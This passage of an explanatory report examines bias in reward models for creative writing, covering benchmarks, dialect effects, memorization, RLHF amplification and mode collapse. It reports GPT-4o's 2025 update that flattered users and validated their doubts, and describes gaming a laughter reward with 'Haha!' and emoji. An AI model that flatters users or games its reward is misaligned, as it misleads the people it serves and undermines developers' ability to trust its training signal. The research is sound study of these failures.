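Across both languages, the scoring models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The paper compares this with 81.8% for generative models, but that figure is one model's score in English. The three generative models averaged about 67% in English and 62% in Chinese.

The scoring models also varied widely around their average. RM-Mistral-7B matched the assessors on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs. The margin of error is under 3 percentage points, so this model clearly did better than chance and had learned something relevant. AceMath-7B comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its poor results on poetry and fiction are weak evidence about reward models in general.

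AceMath's English results are also questionable because, in the version of the paper dated 29 January 2026, they are almost identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model. The two have the same average (46.8%), the same standard deviation and the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres. They differ only on functional documents, at 48.0% and 49.0%. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one row is probably a copying error, and anyone citing either model should check the latest version. A correction would barely change the overall average, which would rise from 52.7% to about 54% if one model's true figure were 60%. It could matter more for the claim that the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than smaller ones, which depends partly on that row.

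Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much accuracy varied by genre. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the figures for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 pairs and that 18.2% means two correct choices. Random guessing would give a result at least that far from an even split about 6.5% of the time. The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. There seem to have been about 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 general language models tested as judges chose the assessors' favorite less than half the time. Those models may share a preference in scripts that the four English assessors didn't have.

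To interpret any of these scores, a developer needs to know how well another person would do. Suppose each assessor has an 80% chance, independent of the others, of picking the text that most such assessors prefer. The majority vote of three assessors then picks that text in about 90% of pairs, and a fourth assessor agrees with the majority vote in only about 74%. A model that agrees with it in 82% of pairs would be doing better than a typical assessor.

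The test also measures agreement with the shared taste of a trained panel. The assessors had eight hours of training, during which they discussed their disagreements over 50 practice texts, and the team dropped pairs without enough agreement. A model that scores near 50% hasn't learned the panel's shared preferences, but it may still predict what a magazine's subscribers like. Length may still have some influence too. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if every pair were closely matched in length.

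### Do written reasons improve the verdict?

Ying and colleagues suggest that reward models for subjective writing may need to reason in words before they choose. But on LitBench, the dataset of Reddit story votes, a generative reward model that wrote out its reasoning was less accurate than one that gave its verdict directly.

The averages overstate the case for reasoning. The two generative models with 7 billion parameters both belong to the RM-R1 family and both reason in writing, but their English scores differ by 25 points, while the averages for generative and scoring models differ by only 15. Something other than the presence of written reasons must therefore have a large effect, and the two RM-R1 models do have different base models. WritingPreferenceBench doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the generative and scoring models also differ in their base models and training.

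The general language models in the same study gained nothing from reasoning either. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning, had the highest accuracy in English at 68.7%, compared with 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus with reasoning and 48.1% for OpenAI's o3. Across the 14 judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges, but they are evidence against the idea that reasoning is enough to make a judge accurate.

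Both findings could be right if reasoning helps with some labels and hurts with others. The assessors for WritingPreferenceBench followed a rubric with standards for each genre, so a reward model that writes down similar standards and applies them imitates how those labels were made. Voters on r/WritingPrompts had no rubric, and the written criteria that Spangher and colleagues tested captured only about 57% of what was predictable in their votes. A model that has to justify its choice may focus on what such criteria capture and neglect the rest. This explanation fits the trained reward models better than the general judges, which were told to consider creativity, style and emotional effect and still did poorly.

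LitBench is probably the better evidence on reasoning, because it compares models within one dataset, though the data comes from a single forum. To settle the question for a particular product, a developer can train the same base model twice on the same labels, once with written reasons and once without. The developer can then test both versions on choices made by the intended readers, and should present each pair in both orders.

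### Agreement with different groups

Suppose a reward model matches 70% of all readers' choices. If three-quarters of those choices come from one group, the model could be matching 80% of that group's choices and only 40% of everyone else's. The developer can find this out only by testing each group separately.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of different groups. One source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from surveys of the US public, with answers from 60 overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, income and religion. Each possible answer *c* to a question received a reward score, and Elle converted the scores into shares:

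$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_k e^{r(k)}}$$

Elle then compared these shares with the shares of people in each group who had chosen each answer. For a question with *N* answers in a natural order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the alignment is

$$A = 1 - \frac{D}{N-1}$$

where *D* is the average number of steps along the scale that responses would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

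A reward model can get a high alignment value without matching a group's opinions. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers to a question, and the reward model gives exactly the reverse distribution, the alignment is still 0.67. A model that scored all four answers equally would get 0.83.

Elle also used PRISM, the dataset of scores for chatbot replies, with a different measure of distance. Alignment with all the PRISM participants together ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group. Part of the difference between models may come from the size of their scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would leave its ranking of the answers unchanged but make its shares far more extreme.

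Elle therefore puts more weight on which groups each model matched best. On OpinionQA, the seven reward models ranked the groups fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for supporters of different parties, but only 0.05 for US citizenship. The models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

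This resemblance does not show that these people labeled the training data. A reward model that barely distinguishes between answers gives each one a similar share, so it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Some of these models may well have this problem, since three of the seven were about as likely to reward an absurd, unrelated sentence as a meaningful one in a separate test of stereotypes. A developer can test for this by adding a dummy model that scores all answers equally and checking whether the groups rank in the same order of similarity to it.

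Elle also tried telling the reward models whom to represent, for example by adding a short biography to the prompt. All three versions had very small effects, and most models matched the target group better without them. Elle collected most of the data between July and September 2024, when the models were already about a year old, so newer ones might respond better. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that describing the magazine's subscribers will make a reward model score stories as they would.

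### The same answer in another dialect

A reward model can also serve a group badly because of how its members write. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with its own grammar and pronunciation. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 prompts from the test set RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and converted the texts to AAL with fixed rules. For instance, the rules drop some uses of "is" and respell words to reflect AAL pronunciation.

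All 17 reward models in the study were less accurate on the converted texts. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one case, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but it preferred an answer that disclosed a PIN when the question left out the word "is".

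The comparison assumes that the better answer stays better after conversion. In an earlier check, AAL speakers rated the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural, so some of the drop may reflect unnatural text rather than dialect. RewardBench also labels some pairs by treating the stronger language model's answer as the preferred one, so not all of the original labels are human judgments.

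Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of matching texts. All 17 models scored the mainstream English answers higher than their machine-converted AAL versions. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, nine models scored the AAL version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were social media posts without a prompt, unlike what reward models normally score. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on converted text is therefore fairly good, but it is less clear that they score AAL lower when people write it.

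When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), the models still gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English. Whether this is a bias depends on what AAL speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less appropriate for its role than a mainstream one. The same people might feel differently about a story whose narrator grew up speaking AAL. A developer would need to ask them to choose between versions of such stories and check whether the reward model gives higher scores to the versions they prefer.

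When a developer compares two groups using 200 pairs from each, and accuracy is about 70%, the margin of error on the difference is around 9 points, so a 4-point gap like the one above could not be distinguished from sampling error. Groups can also differ in how consistently they choose, which limits how many of their choices any model can match. The developer should therefore run the repeat test on both groups before attributing a gap to the reward model.

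### Changing one thing at a time

After finding a bias, the developer can look for its source by changing one part of the process and keeping the rest the same.

| Suspected source | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | The people who label the pairs | The pairs and the base model |
| Texts | One feature of the stories | The people who judge them |
| Base model | The model that the developer trains | The labeled pairs |

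In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) altered chatbot answers to study five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they made counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both carried any side effects of rewriting.

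Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the preferences of four reward models. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the choices of a reward model, so the model favored features that people slightly disliked. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of comparisons.

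The average combines quite different cases. Reward models and people both overwhelmingly preferred answers with lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, assessors preferred it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In a Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of 0.64 and 0.18. The models could easily have learned from the original labels to score lists higher, but those labels showed only a slight preference for jargon. Even that preference may have been for detail rather than jargon itself, since answers full of technical terms may also be more detailed.

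The people in the new experiment weren't the assessors who had labeled the training data, so the gap between the reward models and people might only reflect a difference between the two groups. This is possible for jargon, where the two groups' choices did differ. For vagueness, length and sycophancy, each feature was related to people's choices in about the same way in the training data and the new experiment. On vagueness in particular, the reward models seem to differ from both groups.

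A developer can do the same with the piano story by having an editor write two versions, one in which the heroine finds the letters and one in which she doesn't, keeping the prose as similar as possible. If the reward model scores the version with the letters much higher but the original assessors are evenly divided between the two, the assessors' liking for hidden letters can't be the reason.

### What the pairs happened to contain

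Reward models can also learn accidental patterns in how someone assembled the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different selections of users from PRISM. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the copies and absent for the other five. The researchers measured memorization as

$$M = \bar{p}_{\text{seen}} - \bar{p}_{\text{unseen}}$$

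where the two terms are the average probabilities that the copies gave to the human's actual choice. If copies that had seen a pair gave that choice 90% and the others gave it 40%, *M* is 0.5, and the models got the pair right mostly by remembering it.

The replies in PRISM come from 21 chatbots. Apart from how strongly people had preferred the winning reply, the best predictor of the reward models' behavior was which chatbot had written each reply. The models did well on unseen pairs in which a generally popular chatbot won, but they had to memorize the exceptions. They seem to have learned to recognize each chatbot's style and score it by the chatbot's popularity. People may have preferred the popular chatbots for their accuracy or tone, and a policy could imitate their style without having either.

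This shortcut may also affect stories. If a developer pairs work by celebrated authors with stories from one language model, a reward model can learn to identify the language model and ignore the quality of the writing. To check for this, the developer can test the reward model on pairs in which both stories come from the same writer or language model. The developer can also leave one language model's stories out of the training data and measure how far accuracy falls on them.

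Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the analysis on COMMUNITY, a dataset in which the replies to each message all come from the same chatbot. The reward models did unusually badly on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the researchers suspect an artefact of how the dataset grew. Because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, the data can't distinguish such an artefact from a real difference in taste. The researchers describe all their results as associations, and the individual estimates are noisy because there are only five copies per unseen pair.

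Developers sometimes introduce one bias while trying to remove another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of about 170 and a padded version of the correct answer with nearly 480. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when that answer was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, sometimes preferring the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

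The researchers could detect the reversal because the problems have known correct answers. A developer who balances a dataset of stories by length has no such answers and needs new human judgments to check whether the reward model now penalizes stories that deserve to be long.

### Tastes from before the first label

A reward model's base model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained on any preference judgments. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the base model's value biases remain in the reward model. They studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had the reward models score every word in two psychological word lists as an answer.

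One list contains words for agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and the other contains words for communion, meaning relationships with others, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 positively worded questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Llama version gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love". Before any preference training, the base models' probabilities for these words already differed in the same way.

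Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the Llama and Gemma base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In other runs, around 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third model family. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

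Because the labels were identical, the assessors can't have caused the difference between these reward models. But the experiment used one-word answers rather than short stories, and nobody has shown that a Llama-based reward model would prefer stories about ambition. Comparing two base models also shows only how they differ. If pretraining had led both Llama and Gemma to favor tidy endings, their reward models would share that preference, and the developer might mistakenly attribute it to the assessors.

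A developer with enough labels can estimate the effects of assessors and base models together. Suppose thriller readers and magazine subscribers label the same pairs of stories, and the developer trains four reward models, one for each combination of label set and base model. The figures below are invented. Each is a reward model's average score for stories with letters minus its average score for quiet stories.

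| Labels from | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller readers | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Magazine subscribers | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Changing the assessors moves the difference by 0.8 with either base, and changing the base moves it by 0.4 with either group. The assessors matter more here, but the base still determines which kind of story scores higher when the subscribers are the assessors. The developer should train each version several times with different random starting points, since two runs on the same data can also give different results.

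### Which biases come from the assessors

Assessors are a likely source of a reward model's bias toward a feature if they prefer that feature in pairs that differ in little else, and if labels from other people would produce a different reward. The preference for lists meets the first condition, at least when tested with new assessors in place of the original ones. It is an assessor bias only if the intended readers like lists less than the assessors do. The differences between trained and general readers of fiction are also good candidates for assessor bias, because the two groups reached opposite verdicts on the same excerpts.

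The reward models' preference for vague answers probably didn't come from the assessors, since people's choices don't explain it. The assessors clearly didn't cause the agency and communion gap between Llama and Gemma, or the newer models' bias against long answers if that came from curation. They are partly responsible for the preference for particular chatbots, which began with real human choices. But the reward models learned to reward a chatbot's style wherever it appears because their training pairs let them use style as a shortcut.

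Mire and colleagues found that African American Language (AAL) is rare in the datasets used to train reward models. That rarity would be enough to make the models less accurate on AAL even if every assessor had been fair. Assessors who marked down the few AAL texts they saw could have had a similar effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have AAL speakers and other assessors label the same pairs of texts, written by people in both AAL and mainstream English, which nobody has yet done.

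For most suspected biases, a sensible first test is to have the original assessors judge about 100 counterfactual pairs, because this requires no new training. If the assessors don't prefer the suspected feature, replacing them is unlikely to remove the bias from the reward.

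## How training on the reward enlarges small biases

Training on a reward model that scores one kind of story slightly higher than others can produce a policy that writes almost nothing else. The strength of this effect depends on the score difference, how tightly the developer constrains the policy to stay near its starting point, and what the policy tended to write before training.

### From a score difference to a habit

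Developers usually train the policy on an adjusted reward, which is a story's score *r*(*s*) minus the penalty β log(π(*s*)/π₀(*s*)) for moving away from the starting model π₀. If story *x* has a higher adjusted reward than story *y*, training makes *x* more likely. Its penalty then grows until the two adjusted rewards are equal. At the end of this process every story has the same adjusted reward, and solving for π gives

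$$\pi(s) = \frac{\pi_0(s)\, e^{r(s)/\beta}}{\sum_{s'} \pi_0(s')\, e^{r(s')/\beta}}$$

If 62% of the judgments in a pool favor the letters story over the quiet one, the score difference is 0.49. If the two stories are equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the letters story is e^(0.49/0.1), or about 134, times as likely as the quiet one after training. It gets about 99% of the probability, although 38% of the judgments favored the quiet one.

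Dividing the scores by β raises the assessors' odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, that is the tenth power, which turns a small majority into a much larger one.

| Judgments that favor *x* | Policy writes *x*, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 62% | 62% | 73% | 99% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the policy reproduces the assessors' split only when the penalty weight β is 1 and the starting model assigns all outputs equal probability. With no penalty, the policy gives one output all the probability even if only 51% of assessors prefer it.

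A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Majority labels inflate score differences, so a developer who uses them will get a more one-sided policy at the same β. The formula describes the end point of training, but developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues expect early stopping to reduce the distortion but not remove it, because training still moves toward the same end point.

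None of this is necessarily a fault. If each reader gets one story and the developer doesn't know individual readers' tastes, always writing the majority's favorite suits 62% of readers, while writing it 62% of the time would suit only 53%. When a question has one right answer, as 17 × 24 does, the policy should give that answer, 408, every time.

Training on the reward can enlarge a mismatch between assessors and readers. Suppose only 45% of the magazine's subscribers prefer the letters. The assessors overstate that preference by 17 percentage points, but the trained policy writes letters 99% of the time, even though more of the subscribers prefer the quiet story. Even when the assessors do match the audience, readers who like quiet stories lose out because they almost never get one.

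### What the starting model already favors

The formula multiplies the starting probability by the effect of the reward, so the starting model's biases carry over. Suppose the starting model writes a quiet story 99 times in 100. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the same score difference of 0.49 raises the share of letters stories from 1% to only 1.6%, so the starting model's bias largely remains. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 enlarges the assessors' bias and raises the share to about 58%.

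Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models and found that the starting model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspect that length is part of the reason. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts usually have far lower probabilities.

The two biases can also favor the same responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to favor the response that a base model found more likely, even when both responses were equally correct. More labels wouldn't remove this preference for typical responses, because a reward model that fit the labels perfectly would still have it.

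To see the effect, write the reward as *q*(*s*) + α log π₀(*s*), where *q* is everything else the assessors like and α is their taste for the typical. The trained policy is then

$$\pi(s) \propto \pi_0(s)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(s)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has three equally good ways to end a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.2, assessors would pick the most common ending over the least common about 55% of the time, a preference that few developers would notice. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 3, and training changes the shares to 78%, 17% and 5%.

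### Fewer kinds of story

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and there is a fair amount of evidence for it in creative work. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites experiments in which RLHF produced less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. It also cites research in which base models did better than their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing.

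*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern of characters named Elias and lighthouse settings to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. According to *Narrative Flattening*, they found the source of such recurring details in preference data rather than pretraining text. This doesn't prove that people prefer these details, since preference datasets often contain outputs and choices by other language models.

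It is less clear how much of the loss of variety comes from training on preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an analysis in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA got answers with the same meaning every time they were asked. But these questions have correct answers, so consistency may be a good thing there. *Narrative Flattening* also notes that most studies of creative writing compare a base model with a single finished version, which can't show which stage of training reduced variety. The effect of supervised fine-tuning varies too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it left some models less varied than the target texts and others more varied.

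The best-documented case of a small bias that grew is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", which appeared 175% more often in its answers after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins roughly 80 times as often as other answers.

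The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only to that setting. OpenAI thinks reusing model outputs helped it spread, because answers with goblins ended up in the fine-tuning data for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human judgments, so this example shows training enlarging a bias, but the bias may not have come from assessors.

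### Jokes picked by a scorer trained on votes

A reward for funny jokes could enlarge a preference for insulting ones. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six open language models 10,000 joke setups from r/Jokes and had each model write five punch lines per setup. They scored the punch lines with a model trained to predict a joke's upvotes, whose predictions correlated with the real votes at about 0.5, and kept the highest-scoring one from each set of five.

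Among the jokes the researchers kept, average humor scores were up to 7% higher for more stereotypical jokes and about 6% higher for toxic jokes than for inoffensive ones. For individual models, the increases reached 10% for stereotypes and 20% for toxicity. The researchers didn't train a policy on these scores. Choosing the best of five jokes applies the same pressure more mildly than training would, so the experiment shows which way training might push a policy but not how far.

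There are three possible sources for the pattern.

- **The voters** may have liked offensive jokes. Dogra and colleagues only speculate about this. They could have tested it by checking whether stereotypical jokes on r/Jokes received more upvotes.
- **The scorer** may have learned a shortcut that the votes don't support, which is possible with a correlation of only 0.5.
- **The generators** supplied a lot of offensive material. More than half of all the punch lines contained stereotypes before any selection. The setups had no stereotypes in them, but all came from jokes that did, so they invited this.

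A general language model also favored stereotypical jokes, suggesting that the voters are not the only cause. When the researchers asked it to rate the jokes, it rated 81% of the strongly stereotypical ones "hilarious", compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. However, the same type of rater also classified which jokes were stereotypical, so a quirk in how it labels edgy text could affect both ratings. Asking the generators not to be offensive lowered the share of stereotypical jokes from 61% to 44% for one model and from 61% to 52% for another, but barely changed toxicity.

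People judged only satirical headlines written by three language models. The headlines they found funny contained stereotypes more often than the others. For GPT-4, the rates were 20.5% and 9.1%. Across the three models, the reported percentages imply that 21% of 117 funny headlines and 13% of 158 unfunny ones contained stereotypes. That gap could be due to chance. The toxicity results are harder to interpret, because the detector flagged over 80% of the original serious news headlines as toxic.

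So the experiment doesn't identify the cause. It also compares jokes with different setups, and a setup that invites a stereotype may simply be better. A developer could learn more by writing two punch lines for each setup, one with a stereotype and one without, and having both the scorer and the intended audience rate them. The makeup of that audience matters because men and women differ in how offense affects their enjoyment of a joke.

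### Laughter as a reward

A developer might try to avoid votes by rewarding whatever makes an audience laugh. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) tried this with a simulated audience. Two language models chatted about office tasks such as sorting a supply closet, and one, the policy, could earn a reward for being funny. A third model continued the conversation as another participant, and the reward depended partly on the probability that the third model's next message would begin with laughter.

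Some empty replies scored extremely high. Adding "Haha!" to a reply multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by almost 600 on average, and adding a laughing emoji multiplied it by more than 300. Adding "Okay." had almost no effect. The policy was also rewarded for its partner's laughter, because the audience model was more likely to predict another laugh after the partner had laughed, whatever the policy had said.

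Larson removed laughter from both speakers' messages before the audience model read them. This worked for the expressions the filter covered, but it missed "xD" and three emoji, which still raised the probability of laughter by a factor of at least 80. Banning more expressions would help only until someone found another that the filter missed. The filter might also remove a real signal, since a person may enjoy a joke more when the teller laughs, but nobody tested this.

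Larson also tried rewarding surprise, by checking whether a reply differed from a model's ordinary predictions but matched its predictions for a twist. Replies with their words in random order passed this check 13 times out of 50, and witty replies passed 12 times. A test for fluent language caught the scrambled replies, but the two checks together also rejected some witty ones, so Larson dropped the idea.

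These were deliberate attacks, and there was no sign that the policy learned them during training. Training did little to improve humor. In the last of three runs, the overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and the number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000, but the overall score also covered relevance, repetition and formatting. The laughter component rose by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance, and two repeat evaluations also fell short. No panel of people judged whether the trained model was funnier.

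Human ratings didn't solve the problem either. Larson tested a scorer trained on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions. It could rank new captions, but its rankings of conversational replies ran opposite to the audience model's, so a reward learned from one kind of joke may not work for another.

### When preference training adds nothing

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, found no benefit from preference training. They wanted to avoid the repetition seen in an earlier experiment, where about 90% of ChatGPT's 1,008 jokes were variations on the same 25. So they had two large models write jokes in six comic styles, such as "the Cynic" and "the Absurdist", with 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. Another language model ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs.

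The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the ten highest-ranked jokes per prompt. They then trained it further with direct preference optimization on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked jokes. On 400 new prompts, the fine-tuned version had a rating of 1,128 and the preference-trained version 1,124, so the fine-tuned version would win about 50.6% of comparisons between them. A second judge model put the preference-trained version slightly ahead. Weighting all 24 jokes by rank gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning.

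The likely reason is that the first stage, which used only the jokes the judge ranked highest, had already taught the model most of what the judge liked, so the preference pairs had little to add. A developer who fine-tunes on stories that Ruth selected is also training on Ruth's taste, even without a reward model.

The labels also came from a language model, so little can be inferred from the result about training on human preferences. Three people judged 60 pairs of jokes, and the judge model matched their consensus on 58.3%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Ajayi and Mitra consider the match well above chance, but if the evaluators had only two options, 58.3% is hard to distinguish from chance.

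### Users who judge replies to their own messages

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

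A modest increase in the weight of a biased reward might be enough to make flattery the more likely reply. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on the reward from users' votes. If the second reward has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.05 lower overall. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the flattering reply 38% of the time. If the weight rises to 0.8, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher overall, and the policy gives it 73% of the time.

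Before the release, expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

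OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that removes only the vote-based reward. It made several changes at once, and the model's memory of past conversations may have worsened the sycophancy in some cases. Still, the explanation is plausible, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also attributes the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback.

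Someone who votes on a reply to their own message is an unusual assessor. Ruth has no personal stake when she compares two stories about a piano, but she does when she asks ChatGPT whether her own story is ready for a magazine. "This is wonderful" is pleasant to read, and she votes before any editor has seen the story. She also usually sees only one reply, so she can't compare the praise with useful criticism, and she votes only if she feels like it.

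Yet Ruth is the person the reply is for, and she knows better than any hired assessor what she wanted. Any bias in her vote would be a difference from what she herself would think later, perhaps after three magazines have turned the story down, rather than a result of her belonging to the wrong population. A developer can measure that difference by asking some users to rate the same reply again after a month. It could also show the exchange to people who didn't write the story and see whether they value the praise as much.

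The users who tried the update before its release had the same stake in the replies, so their approval was a poor check on a reward based on users' approval. The expert testers judged from a different position, which is probably why they noticed something.

### When training does please its audience

Training on subjective rewards can work. Human evaluators preferred stories from the policy trained on screenwriters' judgments to Gemini's stories. Larson cites mixed evidence for cartoon captions. Direct preference optimization improved a model's best captions, but RLHF did worse overall than generating several captions and picking the best. The people who first tried the flattering version of GPT-4o also liked it.

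A policy can please individual readers and still become monotonous. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which people wrote stories with help from AI, which raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. The same could happen to stories a policy writes on its own, and assessors who compare one pair at a time would have no way to notice.

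A developer can check for this effect by having the policy write 200 stories before training and 200 after, from the same prompts, and counting how many in each set end with a twist. If the share rises from 50% to 90%, and 62% of the intended readers prefer the story with a twist in any one pair, the next step is to give some of those readers ten of the new stories in a row and ask whether they want to read another.

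## Reducing assessor bias and representing different tastes

The most direct way to correct an unrepresentative panel is to recruit people who resemble the intended readers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the creators of PRISM, the 2024 dataset of chatbot ratings, recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries. In Britain and the United States they matched samples of 300 people to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and elsewhere they balanced gender where they could. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking. Quotas correct only the traits they cover, and only among people who sign up for paid online studies.

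### Reweighting the labels

If the labels already exist, a developer can change how much each one counts. Every label from group *g* gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ among the readers}}{\text{share of } g \text{ among the labels}}$$

and training multiplies the loss for that pair by the weight. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 prefer the letters story. Group 1 supplied 60% of the labels but makes up only 30% of the magazine's subscribers. Its labels get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and group 2's labels get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The letters story's share of the weighted choices is then

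$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 1.75 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

instead of 62%. The fitted score difference moves from +0.49 to −0.36, so the quiet story now comes out ahead without a single new label.

Unequal weights make the result less precise. In this example, 100 weighted labels give about as much precision as 73 unweighted ones. If group 2 had supplied only 5 of the 100 labels, each would need a weight of 14, and the whole set would give about as much precision as 10 unweighted labels. In that case, it would be better to recruit more people from group 2.

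Reweighting also assumes that the assessors in each group resemble the readers in that group. The trained writers who judged excerpts by AI and by their peers were all between 25 and 35, so reweighting their labels could not make them represent the tastes of a 60-year-old editor. Weighting by age and gender doesn't help either if assessors and subscribers differ mainly in how many spy novels they have read. A developer can sometimes find better groups by having assessors and a sample of subscribers judge the same 30 pairs, then grouping everyone by their answers.

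Even with perfect weights, the reward model gives each story only one score. In the example, 41% of the subscribers' choices favor the letters story, but a policy trained on the corrected reward would mostly write quiet stories.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Two stories can have equal pooled scores because readers are indifferent between them or because readers are sharply divided. A distributional reward model is meant to distinguish these cases by predicting a range of scores for each story. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooled scores follow the Borda count, proposed one such method.

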